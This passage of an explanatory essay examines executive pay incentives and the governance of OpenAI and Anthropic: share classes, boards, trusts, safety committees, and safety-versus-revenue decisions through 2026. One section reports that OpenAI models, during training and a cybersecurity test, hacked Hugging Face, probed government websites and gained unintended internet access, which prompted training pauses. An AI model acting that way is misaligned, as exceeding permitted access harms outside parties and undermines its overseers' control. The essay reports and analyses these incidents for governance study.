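Bank executives may also have already made enough money to soften their losses. Dick Fuld, who ran Lehman Brothers, supposedly lost $1 billion on its stock, and his case has been used as proof that pay was harmless. The Baseline Scenario's *The Myth of Dick Fuld* (2009) describes research by Lucian Bebchuk, Alma Cohen and Holger Spamann that challenges this use. They calculated that between 2000 and 2008 the top five executives took out about $1 billion in bonuses and share sales at Lehman and about $1.4 billion at Bear Stearns. *Bank Executive Compensation And Capital Requirements Reform*, by Sanjai Bhagat and Brian Bolton, also sets out the view that pay encouraged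 executives to take excessive risks that benefited them at the expense of long-term shareholders.

If nearly all banks paid their chief executives heavily in stock and bonuses, the practice could have made the whole industry more reckless without creating much difference between banks, so comparing banks can't show whether it did. The result is still good evidence against the idea that a larger stake makes a chief executive safer, and it fits the theory of risk-shifting.

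Options can add to the appetite for risk because their holder gains when the share price rises but loses nothing more once it falls below the fixed purchase price. An option to buy a share at $50 is worth $5 on average if the share is equally likely to end up at $40 or $60. If the share is equally likely to end up at $10 or $90, its average price is the same but the option is worth $20. Carline, Pryshchepa and Wang found that when the new accounting rule weakened executives' option incentives, the affected companies became 8% less risky, partly by closing riskier lines of business. *CEO Risk Taking Equity Incentives and Workplace Misconduct* (Chircop, Tarsalewska and Trzeciakiewicz, 2024) linked chief executives' incentives to take risks with more violations of health, safety and labour rules, apparently because companies cut discretionary spending and gave employees more work.

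### Deferral and clawback

After the financial crisis, regulators tried to keep bankers exposed to the results of their decisions for longer. Under deferral, a bank pays part of a bonus years later and can reduce that part if losses or misconduct come to light. Clawback lets the bank demand the return of money it has already paid, which is harder than withholding it because the banker may have spent the money or may fight the claim in court. From 2015 British regulators required banks to be able to reclaim bonuses for at least seven years. In October 2025 they shortened the deferral of senior bankers' bonuses to four years, partly to help British banks compete for staff. Rules adopted after a crisis can evidently become an obstacle to recruitment as time passes. OpenAI's profit cap similarly became an obstacle when rivals offered ordinary shares.

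The main American rule is narrower. Since 2023, listed companies have had to recover executives' incentive pay if corrected accounts show that it was too high, even if the executives did nothing wrong. The rule applies to pay based on financial results, so shares that vest only with time are exempt. A dangerous AI release would not trigger it unless the company's accounts were also wrong.

There is less evidence on whether these rules work. In the experiment with Indian loan officers, delaying rewards by three months weakened the incentive for both good and bad behavior. The officers put between 5% and 14% less effort into checking applications, but the bad effects of paying for volume were also smaller.

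However, this experiment leaves out the main reason to defer pay, which is to wait for better information about results. The researchers already knew which loans had gone bad, so they could pay for quality immediately. A real bank has to wait to find out, and so does an AI developer that wants to reward a safe release. The experiment therefore measures only the drawbacks of delay.

Cole and colleagues also tried something like a clawback. They gave some loan officers 200 rupees at the start, which the officers could lose by approving bad loans. These officers checked applications more carefully and lent more cautiously, but the effect on profit was only moderate. It is unclear how well this would apply to an executive who has $50 million at risk and can hire a good lawyer to contest a clawback.

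Deferred pay also affects who stays. Jochem, Ladika and Sautner (2015), in *The Retention Effects of Unvested Equity*, found that when companies let options vest early, so that a departing chief executive could keep another $1.5 million, voluntary departures rose from 6% to 19%. Long deferral keeps people at a company to face the consequences of their decisions, but it may also make employees who object to the company's decisions reluctant to resign. Edmans, Fang and Lewellen cite a theoretical argument that unvested equity can encourage short-term thinking, because an executive who fears dismissal will do whatever protects her job until the equity vests.

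Longer vesting is increasingly recommended for executives at ordinary companies. Edmans and colleagues note that Britain's corporate governance code raised its minimum vesting period from three years to five in 2018. A year later the CII, the American investors' group, suggested that equity might begin to vest after five years and finish after ten, even if the executive has left by then. But if a large grant vests all at once, a longer period only postpones the executive's temptation to raise the share price. Spreading vesting over many dates leaves the executive with less equity to sell on each date and more unvested equity that could still lose value.

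### Bonuses for meeting safety targets

A company can also tie bonuses directly to safety. In 2024, after a panel blew out of a 737 MAX in flight, Boeing made safety and quality measures count for 60% of the annual bonus score at its commercial aircraft unit. Microsoft made a similar change after hackers broke into its systems and read US officials' emails. Its president, Brad Smith, told a congressional committee in June 2024 that one-third of the individual performance part of senior executives' bonuses would depend on cybersecurity.

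*Workplace Safety Incentives, Board Risk Oversight, and Employee Safety*, a 2022 conference paper, finds fewer injuries at companies that tie managers' pay to workplace safety, and more at those whose bonuses depend strongly on general performance. Companies that already care about safety are presumably more likely to tie pay to it, so the incentives may explain only part of the difference. Managers could also meet safety targets by discouraging workers from reporting injuries.

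A safety bonus is easier to design for injuries than for AI. A factory can count injuries every month, and minor injuries give some warning of serious ones. An AI developer could reward a low number of reported incidents, but that would punish the people who report them. It could reward good scores on safety tests, but then the people who choose the tests would have a reason to choose easy ones. Paying for completed outside reviews, or for problems that staff find before release, avoids some of these bad incentives, since an employee earns more by looking harder for problems.

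The bonus also has to be large enough to matter compared with the executive's shares. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, asked the board to reduce his cash bonus for the financial year that ended in June 2024 because of the security failures. He received $5.2 million, about half of what the bonus would otherwise have been. His total pay still rose 63% to $79 million, because most of it was stock.

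## What the governing documents of OpenAI and Anthropic allow

Pay gives managers reasons to be careful or careless, while company charters, share terms and agreements with regulators determine who can overrule them. These documents are good evidence of who has power but much weaker evidence of how they use it, because a board with the right to halt a release may never do so. Still, an engineer who thinks a model is dangerous has little hope of stopping its release if nobody above her managers has that right. OpenAI and Anthropic have given it to very different bodies.

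### The OpenAI Foundation's two kinds of stock

The OpenAI Foundation holds an ordinary stake of about 26% in OpenAI's business and a special class of stock, Class N, that gives it almost complete control over who sits on the company's board. Orson Aguilar and Catherine Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, point out that the Foundation could sell all its ordinary stock and still control the board. They belong to EyesOnOpenAI, a coalition of more than 50 nonprofit, labour and philanthropic groups.

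The separation lets the Foundation avoid a conflict of interest. Its stake was worth close to $200 billion in September 2026, so a halted release that cut OpenAI's value by 5% would cost the Foundation about $10 billion on paper. If it sold the stock and bought government bonds, its directors could halt the same release without reducing its endowment. They might not want to sell the stock, since selling so much would depress the price and the Foundation would miss any later growth.

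According to Aguilar and Bracy, Class N also gives the Foundation sole authority over "safety and security decisions", a phrase that OpenAI's articles of incorporation do not define. The phrase clearly covers withholding a model that could help someone make a biological weapon. It is less clear whether it covers setting a launch date that leaves testers two weeks instead of six, or cutting the computing power available to safety researchers. Managers could considerably reduce the Foundation's authority by classifying such choices as product decisions.

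### What the attorneys general required

Part of this arrangement rests on promises to public officials. OpenAI accepted conditions in a memorandum of understanding, and in return California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, agreed not to oppose the October 2025 recapitalisation. According to Stokel-Walker, the conditions include the Foundation's authority over the company's directors and the power of its Safety and Security Committee to halt even a release that meets the company's own safety thresholds. If the committee lacked this power, the company could get any model past it by lowering the thresholds.

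Bonta also required the Foundation to keep operating as a genuine nonprofit under California's charitable trust law as a condition of his approval. By July 2026 his office had confirmed to EyesOnOpenAI that it was investigating OpenAI. The Foundation's directors therefore answer to an official who can take them to court if they neglect its mission, a risk most company boards don't face.

But officials can also relax conditions. Jesse Fried, a law professor and critic of mission guardians, told Fortune (2026) that OpenAI's structure might make it hard for the company to list at a reasonable valuation. If so, he said, he would not be surprised if OpenAI asked the attorneys general to modify the 2025 agreement.

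The Foundation's independence also depends on its directors, and almost all of them sit on the company's board. They supervise the business on behalf of the charity while sharing responsibility for its commercial success. Ellen Aprill, a nonprofit-law scholar, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still thinks the settlement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly giving out grants.

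Two of the Foundation's directors have more distance from the business. Stokel-Walker, citing the Delaware attorney general's review of the recapitalisation, notes that Zico Kolter, the computer scientist who chairs the safety committee, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends meetings of the company's board as an observer. He can hear about a risky plan early and report it to the Foundation, but he cannot vote against it at those meetings.

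### Anthropic's five classes of shares

OpenAI has put nearly all its safeguards in one charity, while Anthropic has divided control among several groups. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock-market listing, calls this a "novel capital and corporate governance structure". As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance profit against its public purpose, and its shares determine who decides how to do that.

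| Class | Who holds it | Claim on income | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | Yes | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of general votes in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | None | Only on certain limited matters |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | None | 50.1% of general votes |
| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | Same as Class A | None, unless the law requires a vote |
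| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | None | Elects and removes four of the seven directors |

Despite the shared letter, Anthropic's Class N is almost the reverse of OpenAI's, because it has income and no control.

The Long-Term Benefit Trust has five seats for trustees with no financial interest in Anthropic. In October 2026 four were filled, according to Lichtenberg. The chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative. The others were Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank, the former Federal Reserve chairman Ben Bernanke, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. Trustees serve one-year terms and elect their own successors.

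The co-founders' Class F share decides almost everything else that shareholders vote on, including the election of the other three directors. A Reuters story, reposted in Ya Libnan's *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’* (2026), names two of them as Dario Amodei, the chief executive, and his sister Daniela Amodei, the president, who also chairs the board. The co-founders direct the share by majority vote, so four of the seven are enough. If they cannot form a majority, the share's votes split in the same proportions as the Class A votes. With Class A divided 60 to 40 in favour of a merger, the total in favour would be

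0.6 × 50.1% + 0.6 × 49.9% = 60%,

so Class A holders would decide the matter. Otherwise they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome", in the words of the prospectus that Lichtenberg quotes.

A co-founder loses a place in the group by quitting, dying, selling too many shares or being removed for "cause". Each co-founder has about 240 million Class A shares, worth about $20 billion at the listing price, and can give away 98% of them without losing a say in the Class F vote. If all seven did that, they would control 50.1% of general votes while owning about 0.2% of the company. They have pledged to donate 80%. By Glaeser and Shleifer's reasoning about weak incentives, founders who have given up most of their shares have less reason to rush a release for money. They also have less to lose if the release goes wrong, though each would still have about $400 million in shares after giving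 away 98%.

The Class F share ends once the group has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. Reuters reports that successors to the co-founders count towards this number, so the arrangement could outlast most of the people who set it up. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the prospectus to mean that the founders stay largely in charge indefinitely, and that the trust takes over once enough of them have gone.

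Anthropic set up a Public Benefit Fund that received 846.8 million Class N shares, about 5% of the company, according to Lichtenberg. The shares are worth about $70 billion at the listing price. Unlike the OpenAI Foundation, the fund gets no say over the board from its shares, so it does not decide whether to slow the company down, a decision that would hurt its charitable budget.

### The November 2026 listing

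Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. They sold at $83 each, above the company's proposed range, which valued Anthropic at $1.5 trillion (Oreskovic, 2026, *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*). The public offering raised $93.5 billion, of which $91.6 billion went to the company and the rest to selling shareholders. Anthropic also sold $26.0 billion of Class N shares to AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and an affiliate of the chipmaker TSMC (Anthropic, 2026).

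All seven of these buyers supply chips or computing power. They have no ordinary votes, but they could still put pressure on the board by withholding those supplies, and the share terms don't prevent this.

The need for money could also constrain the board. Mowshowitz calculates from the prospectus that Anthropic had about $131 billion on hand and about $800 billion of commitments for computing. The listing and the private sale brought in nearly $118 billion more before fees, for a total of about $249 billion. That is less than a third of the commitments, so future customers and investors will have to provide most of the money. Outside shareholders could not normally vote directors out for withholding a profitable model, but the directors would still have to replace the money it would have brought in.

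### Who can overrule the trust

Anthropic's trust would be a weak safeguard if the people it is supposed to restrain could easily abolish it. Before the listing, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post on the website AI Lab Watch, complained that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust, and that Anthropic had never shown that the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The lawyers who designed the trust had acknowledged the stockholders' override, and they describe the arrangement as "a kind of modest experiment" in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023).

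The company's charter did not contain this override. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) examined the charter as it stood in early October 2026, before the listing. The charter allowed the trust's special stock to be turned into ordinary stock only with the consent of the trust and a supermajority of several classes of shareholders. loops inferred that the power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published. It also had not published a separate voting agreement, which might bind the trust to choose directors in certain ways.

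According to Mowshowitz, the co-founders and employees can together overrule the trust after the listing. Stokel-Walker also reports that changing the structure requires substantial agreement among several parties. The exact majority required is unclear, because the lawyers' account from 2023 describes a rising supermajority without giving a figure, and Mowshowitz's summary names the groups but no percentage. If overruling the trust required two-thirds of the employees' votes, just over a third of them could prevent it, but if a bare majority were enough, preventing it would take half.

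These terms limit Fried and Reiter's argument that Anthropic's investors can get rid of an overreaching trust. That may have been true of the large investors who held preferred shares before the listing, but a pension fund that buys Class A shares today has very little chance of doing so, because the co-founders outvote all public shareholders combined. The main check on the trust now appears to be people who work at the company.

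Whether that protects the mission depends on the employees. At OpenAI in November 2023, staff had no vote on the board's decision and had to threaten to leave. Anthropic's staff apparently have a formal vote that they and the founders could use against trustees who had blocked a lucrative release. Their Class E shares pay them nothing, but many also own ordinary shares that could lose value if a release were blocked. But founders who wanted to remove a cautious trust would have to persuade the employees, some of whom presumably joined because of the company's safety mission.

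The trust can also lose influence without anyone overruling it, if it leaves a board seat empty. In April 2026 the appointment of Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of Novartis, gave the directors chosen by the trust a majority on the board for the first time, as the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston noted. One of those four directors, Jay Kreps, resigned in May. According to loops, his seat was still empty in early October, leaving three directors chosen by the trust and three others, and under the charter then in force the chief executive broke ties. For more than four months, the trust's directors therefore could not have outvoted the others without winning one of them over.

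### A release that safety staff call dangerous

Suppose managers at each company want to release a new model next month, but safety staff think it would give a competent criminal real help in making a biological weapon. The managers believe that the safeguards are good enough and that a rival is about to release something similar.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group would assess the objection first. This internal body evaluates risks and recommends safeguards under the Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe dangers from AI. The group only advises, and Sam Altman or someone he designates decides whether the model is safe enough, so the staff could lose at this stage even if the group agreed with them.

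The staff's next hope would be the Foundation's safety committee, which can halt the release by itself, but only if it hears about the dispute in time. Kolter and his colleagues might learn of it from the company's reports or directly from a worried employee, and Christiano might hear of it as an observer at a board meeting. A summary showing that the model had met every threshold would not help them much if the staff's complaint was that the thresholds were wrong.

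If the committee stopped the model, OpenAI's shareholders could not remove the committee's members. The Foundation's full board presumably could, and most of that board also sits on the company's board. But directors who replaced the committee during a dispute would have to explain the decision to the attorneys general. If the Foundation's board sided with the committee and managers defied it, the Foundation could replace the company's directors with people willing to dismiss Altman. His dismissal in 2023 was reversed within days.

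At Anthropic, the safety staff would also start with management, but the next step is less clear. Kevin Frazier, a law scholar at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker that he had not seen an explicit requirement that such decisions go to the board. The directors might therefore hear of the objection only if managers chose to tell them or someone else went to them directly.

The trust could not directly forbid the release. *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (Bilanz, 2026) describes it as able to stop company decisions, but *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the prospectus explicitly denies the trustees authority over daily management or strategy. They can give advice and choose directors. Before the listing, Anthropic also had to give the trust advance notice of certain actions, such as transferring a sufficiently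 capable model. This notice was presumably meant to give its directors time to object, though an ordinary product launch may not count as a transfer.

If the board does hear of the dispute and the trust has filled all four of its seats, the trust's directors can block the release by four votes to three if they vote together. If one of them sides with management, they lose by the same margin. The trustees could then replace that director with someone more cautious, but before next month's launch they would have to find a suitable person, agree on the appointment and let the new director study the evidence. If one of the four seats were empty, the board could tie three to three, and the old tie-breaking rule, if still in force, would leave the decision to the chief executive, who in this example wants the release.

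Neither the co-founders nor outside shareholders could dismiss directors chosen by the trust. To reverse a decision to halt the model, the founders would have to persuade a director or get the employees' support to overrule the trust.

OpenAI's arrangement is better suited to stopping a particular model quickly, because a committee can do so without winning a vote on the company's board. Its weakness is that the committee belongs to a charity, and most of the charity's directors also help run the business. Anthropic's trustees are more independent of the business, but they have to work through directors who may not learn of a danger in time. An explicit rule that serious safety objections go to the directors chosen by the trust would largely solve that problem without changing anyone's voting rights.

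### Whether insulation makes restraint possible

The designers of these structures start from the pressures on an ordinary board. In *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, Berkeley law professor Stavros Gadinis gives the example of Elon Musk's bid for Twitter. Even if Twitter's directors had thought Musk was the wrong person to run the company, he says, their duties to shareholders would have obliged them to accept such a high price. Directors of a public benefit corporation could weigh other considerations. A bidder for Anthropic would also need the co-founders' votes, so the kind of takeover described in Hart and Zingales's theory of amoral drift could hardly happen without the founders' support.

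Anthropic gives a similar reason for the trust. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the company wanted its directors to balance profit and public benefit properly at "key junctures", when its decisions would have consequences far beyond the company. The argument is persuasive about outside shareholders, because insulation from them makes restraint possible, but that insulation doesn't make insiders want restraint.

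Critics object that the duty to balance interests is too vague to compel restraint. Experts told the Associated Press that Anthropic had wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Directors who honestly mistake a 10% chance of disaster for a 2% chance, as in the earlier example, could approve a harmful release even after counting the losses to strangers. An outsider would struggle to prove they had balanced the interests badly, because the dispute would be over their estimate of the risk. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, expects the real test to come when the public benefit becomes costly.

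A second objection is about the overseers themselves. Anthropic's founders helped select the first trustees, and Frazier calls the reliance on five individuals "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals". Founders who care about safety might choose better trustees than shareholders would, and the trustees have since elected their own successors. But trustees tend to choose people they already trust, so the founders' influence may last for years. Mowshowitz complains that the trust looks like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. Its members' careers support this, though a former central banker may know more than most safety researchers about making an unpopular decision under pressure. OpenAI has put more technical expertise on the Foundation's board with Kolter and Christiano, who serve alongside directors with closer ties to the business.

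Lévesque goes further, holding that these companies follow the market whatever their legal form. The governing documents cannot disprove this, but they show that OpenAI has a committee and Anthropic a trust that could resist market pressure, while Alphabet has no equivalent of either.

The same powers are a financial risk for some investors. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with its "short-, medium-, or long-term financial interests" and reduce the value of Class A shares. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted that the company's status as a public benefit corporation might lead some investors to discount the stock. EyesOnOpenAI also took up investors' concerns, urging the US Securities and Exchange Commission to pause OpenAI's planned listing, or attach conditions to it, until the company fully disclosed the risks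 of control by a charity that must put its mission ahead of the share price.

Any discount at Anthropic was too small to deter buyers. The shares were priced above the expected range, and the underwriters still used their full option to buy more. Investors in founder-controlled companies have also done well in the past. Lichtenberg cites Jay Ritter's finding that, since 1980, newly listed technology companies with more than one class of shares have beaten comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points over three years, while those with a single class have trailed by 2.4 points. Founders of the most promising companies are best placed to demand extra votes, so the votes may not explain the returns. Few of those companies had a trust or charity with the power to put safety ahead of profit. Anthropic's buyers may have accepted that risk in return for a share in a fast-growing company, or they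 may have paid $83 because they did not expect the trust ever to stop a profitable release.

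## Decisions at AI developers that set safety against money

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have made several decisions in which safety or the company's mission conflicted with financial interests. Some of the outcomes depended mostly on people outside the board, such as employees, state officials or a large customer.

### The dismissal of Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The dismissal put a lot of staff money at risk, because employees were waiting to sell some of their units in a tender offer that reportedly valued OpenAI at $86 billion, about three times its value earlier that year.

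The board had the legal power to dismiss Altman, and no investor could vote the directors out. But nearly all of OpenAI's 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, according to Gioino, and the board gave in. The replacement directors came mostly from senior positions in government and the technology industry, as *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* describes.

Accounts differ on whether OpenAI's board dismissed Altman over safety. Gioino writes that the board reportedly acted partly over safety concerns, while the independent review that Stokel-Walker cites attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust. OpenAI published only a summary of that review. The two explanations overlap, because directors who oversee a dangerous technology depend on the chief executive for information about it, and former directors testified in 2026 that Altman had misled them. One of them had earlier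 said the dismissal was meant to make OpenAI "more able to achieve its mission".

The staff letter fits both loyalty to Altman and a financial interest in the share sale, and so many people signed that comparing signatories with non-signatories can't separate the two motives. Suppose half the staff had large stakes, half had small ones, and 95% of everyone signed. Even if every employee with a large stake signed, the rate among the others was

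2 × 95% − 100% = 90%.

Employees therefore did not need a large stake to decide to sign. But those with a small stake still had a job to protect, and anyone who refused would have stood out. The peer pressure that Kandel and Lazear describe among partners can also turn a workforce against its board.

Ilya Sutskever and Mira Murati, senior people who later left to found their own AI companies, did not give either company a board of this kind. They may have concluded that such boards don't work, or investors may have been unwilling to fund another company with one.

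### Nonprofit control and Musk's lawsuit

In 2024 OpenAI planned to turn its business into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own a significant stake but give up control. Much investment depended on some form of restructuring. The nonprofit's directors could approve the plan, and *Amoral Drift in AI Corporate Governance* explains that normally only a charity's directors and the state attorney general can sue to enforce the directors' duties. So if the directors favour a change, usually only the attorney general can contest it.

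In May 2025 OpenAI agreed to keep the nonprofit in control. Bret Taylor, the board's chair, said the company made the decision after hearing from civic leaders and talking with the attorneys general of California and Delaware. The attorneys general didn't depend on OpenAI's share price, so they could object more easily than anyone inside the company.

Investors got uncapped shares in the same deal, so this was only a partial victory over financial pressure.

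Musk, an early donor to OpenAI, had sued in 2024, alleging that OpenAI had betrayed its mission by working with Microsoft to make money from its technology. On 18 May 2026 a federal jury ruled against him, which removed a serious threat to OpenAI's new structure. The jury may not have decided whether OpenAI had kept its promises, because the defence had argued that Musk sued too late, and accepting that argument would have been enough to rule against him. The case also did not test whether the Foundation would use its powers over a dangerous model.

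### OpenAI's pauses and its postponed listing

According to Zvi, in *The Pacing of the Frontier*, some of OpenAI's models trained for months with access to what amounted to a shared message board. OpenAI noticed only in the summer of 2026, after its models hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, during a cybersecurity test.

In August OpenAI began a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules* (2026). It then paused the training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October, which KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* noted was the second pause in three months. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that a research model had gained limited internet access.

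The two pauses together lasted about 25 days, or 7% of a year, although the first covered only part of the company's training. They were costly for a developer that has committed hundreds of billions of dollars to chips and data centres. Management could order the pauses without anyone's permission, but the Foundation's safety committee can require changes to safety procedures, and managers may have acted sooner because they knew it could intervene.

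But almost any owner would have wanted to pause, because a company whose software has broken into another company's systems and probed government websites faces lawsuits, angry officials and worried customers. The pauses show that OpenAI would give up some training time after an incident, which is weaker evidence of a good safety culture than pausing before one.

Later, in October, OpenAI said it would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). This rule may be more significant than a pause, which delays work by a few weeks, because it makes some kinds of training harder for as long as it lasts. If OpenAI keeps the rule after the publicity has faded, and while rivals train without such a limit, that would be better evidence of restraint than either pause.

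OpenAI also postponed its stock-market listing. It filed confidentially in June, but in September Altman ruled out listing in 2026, saying that with so much happening in safety, this was "an ill-advised moment to go public". Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI's IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount* that the listing could come in 2027 or later. By waiting, OpenAI avoids the pressure of analysts' forecasts while it rewrites its safety procedures.

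OpenAI's decision to delay going public probably didn't cost it much, because private investors were still willing to fund it. Staying private also let it avoid answering shareholders' questions about its recent incidents, so a company that cared only about its share price might have waited too.

### Anthropic's commitment to pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, defined levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* summarises the central promise as a commitment to pause development and deployment if Anthropic could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In the original wording, the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training" in that situation.

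On 24 February 2026, version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) removed the promise. The policy now contains recommendations for the whole industry, a roadmap of safety goals and regular risk reports, some of which outside experts review. The roadmap's goals are not binding, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*, an essay on Anthropic's listing.

Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading developers if it had kept the promise. It raised $30 billion the same month at a valuation of $380 billion, which was based on expectations of very fast growth. The board could change the policy after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Directors chosen by the trust did not become a majority until 14 April, seven weeks after the change, so the trust could advise against it but its directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board.

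Anthropic (2026) presented the new version as a way to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. It was blunter with the press, citing "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*. Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

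Supporters of Anthropic's revised Responsible Scaling Policy have a reasonable case. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an Anthropic insider points out that the policy had always allowed the company to revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* reports that GovAI largely accepted this reasoning and noted that the new version did not lower any existing safeguard. A company that pauses alone may lose its customers to a less careful rival. Fried and Reiter object to mission guardians for the same reason.

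However, many people had understood Anthropic's promise to pause as binding. One critic said employees had told him more than a dozen times that it bound the company in advance so that it couldn't give in to temptation later. Zvi reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some concluded no AI developer's safety promises were worth anything. These critics have a point, because competition was foreseeable in 2023 and a promise to pause has little value if the company can withdraw it when rivals don't pause.

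*The Trillion-Dollar Pause* also observes that Anthropic weakened the policy in stages, each at a higher valuation. After version 2.0 replaced some numerical thresholds with vaguer ones in October 2024, SaferAI, a group that grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9, and then to 1.7 a year later. The link with valuation is limited evidence of commercial pressure, because Anthropic's value had been rising from about $4 billion in 2023 and a stricter policy would also have arrived at a higher valuation. The company's own explanation is better evidence.

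Version 3.2 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect on 29 April (Anthropic, 2026), keeps part of the old promise in another form. It lets the trust demand outside review of the company's risk reports and approve the reviewers. This gives the trust better information, but a reviewer's warning does not stop a model unless someone with the authority to stop it acts on the warning.

### Limits on military use

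In the same week that it dropped the pause, Anthropic took a large commercial risk over a different principle. It had refused to give the US military unrestricted use of Claude, barring its use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. When negotiations collapsed in late February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, and President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology.

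Anthropic lost a $200 million contract, equal to about 0.6% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, but told a court that the dispute put billions of dollars at risk. Anthropic's managers could decide which uses to allow, but the government could punish the company both as its customer and through national-security law. In late March, Judge Rita Lin blocked the designation and the orders, finding that the government had probably retaliated against the company for its speech. A second designation survived an appeal and was still in force in June.

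This case is the strongest evidence that Anthropic has kept to its mission, because the company kept its limits despite a costly public fight with a powerful customer while it was preparing to raise more money.

The limits also have a commercial explanation. Fudan University, in an analysis of Anthropic's public positions, treats them as part of a longer effort to build a reputation for responsibility that strengthens the company's market position. Anthropic was not avoiding the military altogether, as it had moved into defence work early, with a product for national-security clients in June 2025 and a Pentagon contract in July. By late May its valuation had reached $965 billion. Business customers may have liked a supplier that stood by its terms, although most of the rise surely came from fast-growing revenue. Managers could not have known in February that the courts would help them, so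 the later rise in value does not mean the refusal was safe when they made it.

### The restricted release of Claude Mythos

In April 2026 Anthropic had a model, Claude Mythos, that was unusually good at finding flaws in software. Selling it to everyone would have brought in revenue but might have helped criminals break into computer systems. Anthropic instead limited access to around 40 organisations doing defensive cybersecurity work, including Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and Cisco (Fortune, 2026). It wanted them to repair important software before attackers had similar tools.

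Management made this decision a week before the trust's directors became a majority on the board, so the trust could influence it mainly through advice, which works only if managers are willing to listen.

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that the trustee Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left the trust in August to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. The move bears on the trustees' independence because even a trustee without shares can have a financial interest in staying on good terms with managers if a well-paid job might follow. It does not imply that Cuéllar was lenient as a trustee.

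Restricting Mythos also had commercial advantages. It gave some of the world's largest companies a reason to work closely with Anthropic, and it advertised the model's power. In 2019, when Amodei worked at OpenAI, the company held back its GPT-2 model over fears that people would use it to write convincing fake text. Anthropic gradually extended Mythos access to about 200 organisations, and on 9 June it released Fable 5, the first model of its most capable class to go on general sale. The restriction therefore delayed general sales of that class by about nine weeks, which could be long enough to fix many flaws.

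Most government pressure came after Anthropic's decision in April. *Anthropic Tries to Revive the AI Pause* (Internet Governance Project, 2026) describes an executive order from early June under which developers could voluntarily give officials up to 30 days to review a powerful model before releasing it to other partners. The order can't have prompted the decision, though Anthropic may have foreseen that officials would take an interest.

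On 12 June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 or Mythos. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly enough, so it suspended both models worldwide. Amazon's chief executive had told the White House about a way around the safeguards, and at least five other companies had gone to senior officials. The government called the problem very serious but kept its evidence classified. The security expert Katie Moussouris reviewed a public account of the problem and thought the model was working as intended.

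Amazon's part in this is unusual because it was also Anthropic's largest investor and stood to lose money if sales stopped. Its conduct fits the theory that an owner with many other businesses will worry about harm to the rest of the economy. But Amazon also sells its own AI models, so it could have had a competitor's motive. Either way, it did not need voting power to influence what Anthropic could sell.

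### The delay of November 2026

Eleven days after its shares began trading, Anthropic announced that it would delay the first stage of training its next model from November to January. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argued that the industry needed to slow down enough to handle a dangerous period safely. The delay would last at least six weeks, and could last longer if safety work had not progressed enough. In *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Eadicicco (2026) reported a pause in the general release of new advanced models, which would affect revenue sooner than a delay in training.

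Amodei called six weeks a substantial sacrifice, since leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) cites an estimate by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. At that pace, a company that stopped completely for six weeks would still make as much progress in the remaining 46 weeks of the year as it used to make in 92 weeks. Anthropic delayed only one stage of work on one model.

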